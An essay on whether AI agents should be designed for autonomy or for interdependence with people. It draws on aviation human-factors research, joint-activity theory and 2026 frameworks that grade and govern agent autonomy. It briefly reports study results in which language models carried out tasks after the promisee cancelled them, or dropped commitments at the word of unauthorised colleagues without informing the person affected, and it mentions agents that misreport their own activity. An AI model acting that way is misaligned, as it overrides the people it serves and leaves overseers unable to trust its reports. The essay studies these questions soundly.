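# Interdependence or autonomy as the design target for AI agents

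## Two ways to set the goal when building an AI agent

A language-model agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to plan and take actions through tools over many steps. Suppose a company asks one to fix its billing software, which sometimes charges a customer twice. The agent can read the code, search the logs, edit files, run the tests and submit a change. It starts in the evening, and by morning the tests pass and the double charges have stopped.

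One way to describe this success is "it finished without me". No engineer had to answer a question or correct a mistake, and if the agent fixes a harder fault next month, also without help, it has improved. Another description is "we could see, anticipate and redirect the work". Around midnight the agent had traced the double charges to a routine that resends failed payments, and its next step was to change a database table. An engineer who saw that coming could mention that the finance department's monthly report reads the same table, and the agent could take another route without starting again.

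Both descriptions can be true of the same night's work, but as design goals they lead developers to measure and build different things. A developer who wants agents to finish alone will treat every human intervention as a shortcoming and try to remove it, while one who wants people to be able to follow and steer the work will spend effort on showing plans and making corrections easy. Most developers of AI agents aim for less human involvement and describe progress as rising through levels of autonomy. The other goal has a long history in robotics and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in these fields call it interdependence, meaning the complementary relationships that parties to a shared activity rely on to manage what each needs from the other or could benefit from.

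### Agents, automation and autonomy

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how OpenAI and Anthropic use it. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Both definitions involve independence, but OpenAI's is about completing a task without help, while Anthropic's is about deciding how to do it. Neither includes a role for the user after they assign the task.

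Users have to work out that part for themselves, and some find it hard. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when to take over. Some hesitated to prompt the agent because they could not tell how far it would go, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz's *Autonomy Reconsidered* uses a toaster to illustrate the usual contrast between automation and autonomy. A toaster that heats every slice for the same time is automated, because it carries out a fixed pattern whether or not the bread burns. A toaster that sensed the browning and stopped at the right shade would have some autonomy, because it would respond to the state of the world. But writers on aviation use "automation" for cockpit computers that change their own settings as conditions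 change, so much of the research on automation concerns machines that are autonomous by this standard.

Definitions of autonomy conflict too, and Goodrich and colleagues collect several. Under a looser definition, an autonomous robot can take orders as long as they let it choose the steps. Under a stricter one, no other agent may intervene in deciding how the robot pursues its goals. After the engineer's midnight remark, the billing agent is still autonomous under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

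### What a machine can do and what it may decide

Much of this confusion comes from using "autonomy" for two properties. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do unaided, from self-directedness, which is what it may decide free of outside control. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) uses a Roomba that vacuums a room without assistance as its example of self-sufficiency. The early Mars rovers had little self-directedness. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them, and NASA let them do less on their own than they could because a failure would have cost so much.

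Self-sufficiency makes sense only in relation to a task. Goodrich and colleagues capture this with a measure they call fulfilment. Take every course of events that a machine's algorithm can produce within a time limit, from all the starting conditions under consideration, and call that set BP, for behaviour potential. Call the part of it that reaches the goal in time SP, for success potential. Then

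fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. A thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room cool scores 1, given enough time and a strong enough air conditioner, though its repertoire is tiny. The billing agent might come close to 1 on "make the failing test pass" and fall well short on "stop the double charges and break nothing that anyone relies on". To call an agent highly autonomous therefore tells us rather little until we know the task and who drew its boundaries.

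Problems arise when a machine's authority and ability don't match. A machine with more authority than ability is over-trusted. Boeing gave a flight-control program on the 737 MAX the power to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The reverse is under-reliance, as with the rovers, where people pay for ability they don't use. A software company could make either mistake with its billing agent. It could let the agent change live systems before the agent can tell what depends on them, or it could make an engineer approve every file that a competent agent opens.

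The obvious remedy is to raise both properties together, and Bradshaw and colleagues agree that this is the designer's primary challenge. But their diagram of the two properties also has a warning in the corner where both are high, "not well understood". The people working alongside such a machine may be unable to tell what it is doing or when it will finish. I think the case for interdependence depends on whether it holds for machines like this.

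Autonomy could serve as the design target if problems arose only from a mismatch between a machine's competence and its authority, because better judgement about how much authority to grant would then be enough to fix them. But if problems persist even when a machine is both competent and properly authorised, designers have to supply something that more autonomy does not provide.

### From supervisory control to team players

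The scales developers use to grade autonomy go back to work on underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate such vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. No robot could do this work alone at the time, so, as Johnson and colleagues recount, Sheridan and Verplank suggested supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. They also set out a ten-step scale, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone, as a way to gain some benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

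Designers applied the scale far beyond its first use but paid less attention to a forecast in the same report, the founding document of graded autonomy. The forecast was that computers would replace some human functions and put greater demands on others, so that "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish".

Five years later the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it might not, in a paper on the "ironies of automation". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the first irony is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. Unskilled supervisors do not know what to look for when they monitor the machine, and are of little use when they have to take over.

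The evidence came from airline pilots, who worked with increasingly capable flight computers during the 1980s and 1990s. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) collected what they said in conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described automation that was powerful, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short. They asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

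Woods and Sarter call the underlying event an automation surprise. It typically begins when a pilot enters an instruction that suits a different mode, or the computer changes mode by itself. The crew is now mistaken about the settings, but generally misses this on the displays and notices only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and feedback is weak. An overnight coding agent is designed to act without immediate instructions, and many of its users probably have gaps in their understanding of it, so avoiding surprises depends heavily on the feedback it gives.

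This evidence does not give an accident rate. Woods and Sarter found that most such breakdowns in ordinary service had no significant consequences, and they also credit the new technology with safety benefits. Their cases do support a diagnosis of poor coordination between crew and automation, rather than pilot error or too much automation. For instance, when ice on a wing makes lift uneven, the automation can compensate silently until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. In a well-coordinated human crew, the pilot flying would have mentioned much earlier that the plane was taking more effort to control.

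An off switch is a poor answer to this problem. If people can only leave the machine alone or take over the whole task, they don't know what it is doing until things go wrong, and then they must handle a worsening situation without its help. Woods and Sarter liken this arrangement to a machine telling its user "either you do it or I'll do it". Providing more data does not help much either. They distinguish the presence of data from observability, and they judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. A complete log of several thousand agent commands would probably fail that test.

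Engineers had traditionally blamed "human error" when people and machines performed badly together. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) replied that many of these systems work at all only because people adapt to "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". They asked designers to ensure from the beginning that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they see a need. A developer who first maximises what a machine can do alone, and adds an interface afterwards, may find that the machine has no intermediate plan to show and no point at which a user could correct it.

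### What the alternative requires

Christoffersen and Woods treated foresight as part of observability. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, made it a requirement of its own, which gives three:

- Observability means that each party can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge.
- Predictability means that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
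- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

All three apply in both directions. The engineer can warn the billing agent about the finance report, and the agent should be able to warn the engineer that tomorrow's planned release will bring the fault back. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide the right amount of each for the work at hand, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

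Designing for interdependence does not call for a less capable machine. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* describes a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence, which requires some independence first. Drone developers, for example, first had to make an aircraft fly stably and follow a route, then decide what to let it do by itself, and only later work out how several aircraft could operate as a team with their operators. There is little point in steering an agent that cannot find the billing fault, but even one that could complete the whole repair alone may do it better after a remark from someone who knows the finance report.

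Autonomy remains the better goal for some work, as its critics acknowledge. Bradshaw and colleagues accept the aim of minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs, and they describe spacecraft software that NASA designed to run without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late. Human involvement also takes time. An engineer who is watching an agent is not fixing anything else, and that attention may be wasted if the agent would have succeeded anyway. Support for interdependence has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes.

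Whether it does so for language-model agents is less clear than the cockpit research might suggest. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, applies the older argument directly to AI agents, but relies heavily on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. An engineer can explain an objection to a coding agent in a sentence, which no pilot could do with a 1990s flight computer. Language might therefore provide directability with almost no extra design work. But an agent can also write fluent progress reports that don't help the engineer anticipate its next step.

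The question is whether designing agents for interdependence gives developers better quality, speed and safety than moving them up a scale of autonomy. Evidence that people add nothing once an agent is capable enough would strongly support autonomy. Interdependence would be supported if being able to follow and redirect the work improved the outcome even when the agent was the stronger partner. Theory can explain why either might happen, and a robotics competition was an early trial of interdependence as a design method. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a machine partner's autonomy, usually on small tasks, and pooled analyses test whether such effects hold across many studies. Trials with language-model agents are closer to the systems now in use. Observation of deployed agents is closest, but it cannot show how the same work would have gone under a different design.

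## The theory of joint activity and interdependence

The study of language is the source of the claim that working together differs from working alone, even when a person seems to do the same thing in both cases. In *Using language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) imagines playing his part of a Mozart duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with a friend. Someone who heard only his part through earphones might notice no difference. But a soloist decides alone when to begin, when to slow down and how loudly to play, while in the duet each decision has to fit what the other pianist is doing. Clark calls the solo performance an autonomous action and playing the same notes in the duet a participatory action, which a person performs only as part of something that two or more people do together.

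This makes AI agents harder to evaluate. The billing agent might submit the same code whether it worked alone or with an engineer. A reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell how well the agent and the engineer worked together, or how they would have coped if the repair had gone wrong.

Clark thinks conversation is a joint activity, like a duet, rather than a process in which a speaker encodes a message and a listener decodes it. Speakers and listeners adjust to each other as they go, and they can do so only because of their common ground, the large body of knowledge and beliefs they take themselves to share.

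### From duets to teams

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods (2004) extended Clark's account to relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and then to machines. They held that the parties to a joint activity must intend to work together, and that what each does must depend significantly on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end have only worked in parallel. By the same standard, an engineer who hands over a fault in the evening and reads the result in the morning has delegated a task but is not yet engaged in joint activity.

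This account of joint activity does not require a common goal, although Clark's *Social Actions, Social Commitments* describes joint activities as coordination towards what the participants take to be common goals. Drivers on a busy road have to coordinate even though they are going to different places and share little beyond a wish not to crash. The looser account also fits office work fairly well. The engineer wants the double charges removed and the finance department wants its monthly report, and neither has to adopt the other's aim as long as both compromise a little.

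According to Klein and colleagues, a Basic Compact holds such parties together. This is a usually tacit agreement to work together and accept the extra effort that coordination takes. They illustrate it with a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way, so he follows Alice, who is going to roughly the same place. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and pass up a shorter but more complicated route. If a third person made the arrangement, Bob may not be sure that Alice agreed to it. When she turns onto several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and stop following her, and she will then circle back to look for him.

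A direct agreement would have obliged each of them to tell the other before heading off alone, to relax some short-term goals, and to correct misunderstandings that threatened the journey. To keep such an agreement, the parties must be able to redirect each other. They also need what Klein and colleagues call interpredictability, the ability to predict each other reasonably well. Shared routines help with prediction because they make inaction informative. If an agent always announces a database change in advance, an engineer who has heard nothing can assume that the database has not changed.

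### How common ground breaks

People have to keep building and checking their common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. In one conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Although Alan uttered the question at the start, he did not succeed in asking it until Barbara showed that she understood.

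People stop checking when they believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. Until then they look for positive evidence, such as a nod or a fitting reply, because the absence of a complaint proves little. They also try to keep their combined effort low, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let the listener's reaction show whether it needs fixing, since composing a perfect one would take longer. Leaving things vague is therefore sensible when misunderstandings are easy to repair.

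Klein and colleagues give an example in which the need for repair almost went unnoticed. Gary had arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat one of his talks in Vienna, and he asked an assistant to send Dave "the presentation". She sent the slides but not a file of handouts for an exercise, which Gary had also meant. Dave did not know the file existed, so he did not ask for it, and Gary went on believing that Dave had everything. They discovered that the handouts were missing the day before Dave was due to leave.

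The general pattern, which Klein and colleagues call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, is that one party wrongly believes another knows something and takes the lack of questions as confirmation. A user who forgets to tell the billing agent about the finance report is in Gary's position, and an agent that proceeds without asking questions makes the mistake harder to notice. Klein and colleagues doubt that having the assistant repeat the instruction back would have helped, because she would have mentioned the handouts only if she had been unsure about them, and in that case she would have asked. They think Gary should have explained his goal, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna.

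Such breakdowns can be dangerous when people hand over work. On a flight from Dallas to Miami, an airline dispatcher noticed thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the storms. Their information was incomplete, and the dispatcher, who could have explained the detour, was by then busy with about 30 other flights. The storms trapped the aircraft until it ran low on fuel, and the crew flew through them to land.

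Nothing in this account suggests that anyone was incompetent or exceeded their authority, so matching authority to ability would not have prevented what happened. The second control centre did lack complete weather data, and a defender of autonomy could reply, with some justification, that supplying it would have solved the problem. But the captain knew about the storms and could have mentioned them, and saw no need to. A shared display also does not guarantee that people know what others have noticed on it. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which a brigade commander saw an important event appear on the large shared screen and still radioed a staff officer about it, because the commander could not tell whether the officer had noticed.

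### Ten challenges for a machine

In 2004 Klein's group turned this account into ten challenges for designers who want a machine to be a team player. Five concern mutual understanding. The machine should adequately model its partners, act predictably, show its status and intentions, read others' signals, and help direct everyone's attention to what matters. Three more require it to be open to change by accepting direction, negotiating over goals, and treating plans as provisional. The other two require it to make an effort for the sake of the team by entering into a Basic Compact and helping to limit the work of coordination.

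These demands can conflict. An agent that adapts to its user's habits meets one of them, but Klein and colleagues point out that adapting makes it less predictable, which may make the user reluctant to adapt in return. Warnings are also difficult to time. A good partner says that it is struggling before it fails, which requires judging how much trouble is worth mentioning. Designers usually use an alarm with a fixed threshold instead, which tends to go off either too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late to be useful.

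### From dependence to interdependence

Johnson and colleagues wanted terms that engineers could design with, and they begin with a single party working alone. They define capacity as everything a party itself needs to do an activity competently without help, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. In their example, a robot that fetches a can of soda must be able to plan a path, open the refrigerator and recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery charge, and enough speed if someone wants the drink within 30 seconds. A party is independent if it has all the capacities that the activity requires in the given context, and dependent if it lacks any of them.

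Neither definition involves other parties, but interdependence consists of the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required or opportunistic dependencies in joint activity. An agent can therefore have every capacity a task needs and still be interdependent with the engineer it works with.

"Complementary" means that each party contributes something to the joint task. A cargo wagon cannot move without an engine, and although the engine can move without the wagon, it relies on the wagon when the job is to deliver cargo.

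Interdependence is hard, or "required", when a task cannot be done without the other party. It is soft, or "opportunistic", when the task can be done alone but help would make it faster, safer or more reliable. Soft interdependence includes small services such as telling a teammate that you are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that how teams handle such things separates great teams from good ones, but they did not measure this. They identify both kinds of interdependence with an interdependence analysis table, which rates each party's ability to perform each subtask and to support whoever performs it.

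Whether a relationship is hard or soft depends on what one counts as part of the task. If the billing agent only has to stop the double charges, it does not need to know about the finance report. If it must also keep every connected system working, that knowledge becomes part of the capacity it needs. An agent that could not discover the connection by itself would then have a hard dependency on someone who knew about it. A more capable agent might find the report unaided, and the engineer's remark would only save it some time.

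Arranging for help can create further dependencies, as Johnson and colleagues show with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where it leads, a need that exists only while the person relies on the dog. Similarly, a rule that an engineer must approve every database change protects the finance report, but an agent working at midnight has to wait for an engineer who is asleep, so the company needs a way to reach a substitute. Designers who consider only the protection will overestimate the rule's value.

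### Three requirements in two directions

A designer meets Johnson and colleagues' three requirements so that these relationships can work: observability, predictability and directability. The table shows both sides of each requirement, and the person and the machine should each be able to take either side.

| Requirement | One side of the relation | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others | Noticing and interpreting the relevant signals that others give |
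| Predictability | Acting predictably enough that others can rely on it when they plan | Taking the expected actions of others into account in one's own plans |
| Directability | Influencing what others do, by command, suggestion or warning | Letting others influence what one does |

How much of each to provide depends on which relationships the designer has decided to support. The designer aims to provide enough rather than as much as possible, which resembles Clark and Brennan's point that people seek only as much understanding as their purposes require. Klein and colleagues report that designers have added a warning sound whenever the automation is active, and that users usually remove it as a nuisance. Directability can also be excessive, because an agent that changes course for anybody who speaks to it is of little use to the person it works for.

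The three requirements do not capture everything in the ten challenges. Johnson and colleagues map most of the challenges onto them, but they treat the Basic Compact mainly as a prior agreement that makes behaviour more predictable, and they do not deal directly with the effort that coordination takes. This is convenient for engineers, who can build a plan display or a pause button without deciding whether a machine can commit itself to anything. But it leaves open whether the three requirements are enough without that commitment.

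A simple thermostat has a dial that shows the setting, turns the heating on when the room is cold, and lets anyone adjust it. People can therefore predict and control the thermostat, but it cannot anticipate that everyone will leave at noon or warn them that heat is escaping through an open window. It also lacks any intention to work with people, so by Klein and colleagues' conditions there is no joint activity for the dial to support. The thermostat doesn't need to be redesigned, because the dial already meets the few needs people have of it.

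A harder case is an agent that publishes a complete log and a reliable plan but takes no instructions once it has started. An engineer who sees the database change coming can warn the finance department or shut the agent down, which is better than finding out the next morning. But only the engineer adjusts, and the agent's actions don't depend on anyone else's, so the two are not engaged in joint activity, however good the log is.

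The reverse case is an agent that obeys every instruction immediately but does things that nobody anticipates. Klein and colleagues describe a similar case from a flight simulator. Pilots had entered a set of altitude limits for their approach when air traffic control moved them to a different runway. When they entered the new runway, the automation accepted the change but also deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The pilots could give the automation any order, but this did not help them because they misjudged what an order would do.

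### Dialogue as an interface

Language ought to make grounding easier for today's agents than it was for cockpit computers. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues that designers mostly waste this opportunity. In its opening example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the second replies, "Confirmed." Both use the calendar software correctly, but each wrongly assumes that the other is in the same time zone.

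İnan and colleagues blame what they call the interface view of dialogue, in which an agent works out a plan privately and then uses language to issue instructions or report results. In the joint-action view, which they take from Clark, the parties form the plan through the conversation itself. An assumption becomes common ground only after one party proposes it and the other gives evidence of accepting it. "Confirmed" is poor evidence of acceptance, because the second agent would have sent the same reply even if it had a different hour in mind.

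People also leave out time zones. Klein and colleagues reproduce an e-mail exchange in which two co-authors arrange a telephone call for "two o'clock" without mentioning a time zone, though they do discuss a mobile number to try if nobody answers at the office. By the principle of least collaborative effort, such an omission is often efficient, so it can hardly be the fault by itself. The two agents' problem was that they had no comparable way to discover and correct a mistake.

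A compulsory time zone field would fix the calendar example without any theory of dialogue. But İnan and colleagues argue that trying to write every assumption into a message format makes the format burdensome, and that it fails when something unforeseen happens. They would make clarification one of the actions an agent can choose while planning, so that it asks a question when its uncertainty about someone's intentions passes a threshold. They would also keep a record of what both parties have accepted, separate from the agent's private notes, and judge agents partly by whether they raise ambiguities before acting.

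Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites is old, such as a 2023 finding that GPT-4 produced 60% fewer correct readings of ambiguous sentences than people did. In their more relevant earlier work on agents that write code for charts, ambiguous requests lowered success unless the agent resolved them with the user. That result supports asking in some cases but does not show where to set the threshold for asking, and a badly set one would bring back the problem of the alarm that sounds too early or too late. İnan and colleagues also assume that everyone is cooperating in good faith.

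### Can a machine enter into a Basic Compact?

The theory was made for people, and in 2004 Klein and colleagues doubted that it could apply fully to machines. They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter into the rich compacts that people make with each other. They thought a future agent might at best manage a reduced version, as a young child can, while taking language too literally and missing nuance. In their example, a navigation service could find a traveller the shortest or fastest route, but not the least confusing one, because it could not identify which landmarks the traveller would recognise.

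That objection is now outdated, since a language model can ask the traveller about landmarks and adjust its directions. Keeping commitments is a better test of the compact. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six current models on this, using 1,440 episodes set in a company chat channel. In each episode, the assistant promises a team member to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and in most of them somebody then tries to cancel. Only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by company policy, is entitled to release the assistant from it.

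Without a written policy, the models did poorly in different ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the task in 69% of runs after the person it had promised cancelled it, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger models seldom did this, but they gave way too easily to others. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise in 83% of runs when a colleague with no right to cancel the task directly told it to. It also never told the person concerned when an authorised delegate had cancelled the task, though keeping others informed of such changes is a central duty under the compact.

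A single paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise changed this model's behaviour a great deal. The model almost never dropped a promise on the word of someone unauthorised, checked with the right person after every second-hand report of a cancellation, and passed on a delegate's decision in 88% of runs. The paragraph was not enough for the weaker gpt-6-luna, but when that model also kept a ledger of its own commitments, it handled 83% of episodes correctly, up from 49%.

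These results could mean that machines now enter into a modest compact, or that they follow a good set of office rules. Klein and colleagues' own work gives some support to the second reading, since it recommends policies enforced from outside an agent precisely because they don't require its cooperation. But people rely on diaries and written contracts to keep their promises, and we don't conclude that they can't make promises. The agent in this experiment also kept its ledger itself. However, the episodes were scripted and tested who may cancel a promise, which is a narrow part of the compact.

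Another part of the compact is mutual adjustment, for which the evidence is less encouraging. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents different attitudes to risk and paired them in a repeated joint decision that human pairs had made in earlier research. The agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people had, but unlike people they showed little sign of adjusting in response to each other's adjustments. Two agents can evidently reach agreement without the give and take that the compact describes. However, Okada and colleagues did not pair agents with humans, who might draw out different behaviour.

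Klein and colleagues discuss a deeper objection from William Clancey, a researcher on human-machine collaboration. He argued that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets a party have a personal project and not just a job, and he preferred to call agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues had some sympathy but kept the language of teamwork because it might help designers avoid unpleasant surprises. That seems the right choice for practical purposes. An engineer can use a true warning that an agent is about to abandon a repair, whether or not the agent is conscious. Agents that misreport their own activity are a problem for any version of the compact. On present evidence, a machine can keep a limited compact if someone states the terms and the machine has a reliable record of them, which is roughly the reduced version that Klein and colleagues thought possible.

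### How far theory can settle the matter

If the definitions are sound, hard interdependence should shrink as agents become more capable, because it arises from missing capacity. Soft interdependence need not shrink at the same rate, since a timely remark can help even an agent that could manage without it. The case for designing very capable agents around interdependence therefore depends largely on soft interdependence, and on whether the help is worth the attention it requires.

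The right number of participants in a joint activity cannot be determined from theory alone, because it depends on how much each one adds and how much time coordination takes. Klein and colleagues observe that a 400-metre relay typically has four runners and that 24 would be absurd, since the time lost in passing the baton would outweigh the benefit of fresh legs. Runners learned this from races and could not have derived the number four from a definition of joint activity.

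The theory is also too easy to defend because it calls for "enough" support. An analyst can explain any success or failure afterward by saying that there was or wasn't enough observability or predictability. Designers can avoid this by stating in advance which relationships matter for a task and what support each needs, then checking whether people and machines do worse without that support.

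## Levels of autonomy and the case against designing by them

Designers who work with levels of autonomy also commit themselves in advance, but to something simpler than a list of relationships. They decide how far a machine may go before a person has to do something. Many of their scales descend from the one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which researchers usually reproduce in a shortened form:

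1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
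10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The billing agent's change to the database table is at level 5 if an engineer must approve it, at level 6 if the agent waits an hour for objections, and at level 7 if it makes the change and then reports it.

The richer 1978 version ran to three pages, according to Johnson and colleagues, with separate columns for what the person and the computer did and arrows showing how the steps depended on each other. Its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as deciding whether to change one table. Later researchers ignored that limit, and in 2000 Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the scale.

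That same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer then picks a level for each stage. The billing agent could be high on the first two stages, since it searches the logs and traces the fault unaided, and in the middle on the third, where it recommends a repair. It would be low on the fourth if an engineer makes the change. The best-known later scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, went back to a single set of levels. It ranks cars from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can handle any situation that a human driver could.

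### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability. For example, a capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a less capable agent can have a lot if its task is simple.

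To illustrate this, they imagine five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer. In each, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work on the report proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises documents on request and completes lines of code. |
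| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but cannot take control. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only for logins, access keys and approval of consequential steps. |
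| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off. |

In practice, the middle levels can differ only slightly. Before writing the report, the level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while the level 4 agent has already chosen a bullet-point format and asks only for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will approve things without looking. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for agents in a sealed-off environment and for material so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

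They propose that a third party, such as a government institute, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. To find an agent's level, testers would run it alone on a set of tasks and then add help in stages, first approvals and then advice, until it reached a chosen success rate. An agent that reached that rate alone would be at level 5.

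This test ranks agents by how little help they need, which fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. It also detects only hard interdependence. If the billing agent passes alone, the testers put it at level 5 without learning whether an engineer's remark would have led to a better repair.

### Levels in the governance frameworks of 2026

Organisations that deploy agents need a rule for deciding which to review most closely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels as part of such a rule. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Reviewers also score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how many systems it can reach, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, which calls for controls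 such as outside validation. The user's role therefore often makes no difference to the result. A billing agent with access to regulated payment data would be in the highest tier even if an engineer directed its every step.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil with separate scales for what a system can do and what its owners allow it to do. The capability scale goes from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale goes from A1 to A5, and each level has a nickname for the human role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". The review procedure applies the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets an upper limit on permission.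 They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

The company has applied it to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The company therefore holds it at A3, where a person monitors the work and approves consequential steps. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable enough for A3 but is held at A2, where it only gives advice, because its users have no independent record to check its conclusions against and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

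Zheng and colleagues do not compare either system's results across levels of autonomy, so the cases show how a company can reach such decisions but not that the decisions were the best ones. The reasons for the decisions are still informative because they concern what people can check and what they can reverse, neither of which follows from the agent's capability.

### The Defense Science Board and the debate of 2018

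One of the strongest rejections of levels came from the Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense and wanted more autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon its debate over definitions of levels. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the retired officers, technologists and academics on the task force agreed unanimously that the definitions were irrelevant to the real problems. The Board found the idea of levels "attractive" but wrote that using it as a scientific basis for a development roadmap "has been unproductive".

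The Board put much of the blame on readers of Sheridan's work, who had taken his levels for steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle operates at one level at a time. A mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. The same report called autonomy "underutilized", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) pointed out, but the Board considered levels a poor way to plan for more of it. It proposed a framework with three facets instead, which Bornstein presented at a defence industry conference in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015).

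Academic specialists debated levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The engineer David Kaber, who had developed a scale with Mica Endsley, wrote the opening article, and others responded. Kaber conceded that existing scales predict human performance imperfectly, and wanted more detailed ones. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported that he thought, for instance, a car at the engineers' level 3 should involve the driver more in navigation and monitoring. Sheridan also contributed, and Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that he never intended levels to be "a prescription for designing automation".

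Critics in this debate and outside it make four main claims, and the defenders have a reasonable answer to part of each.

### A single rank hides which functions moved

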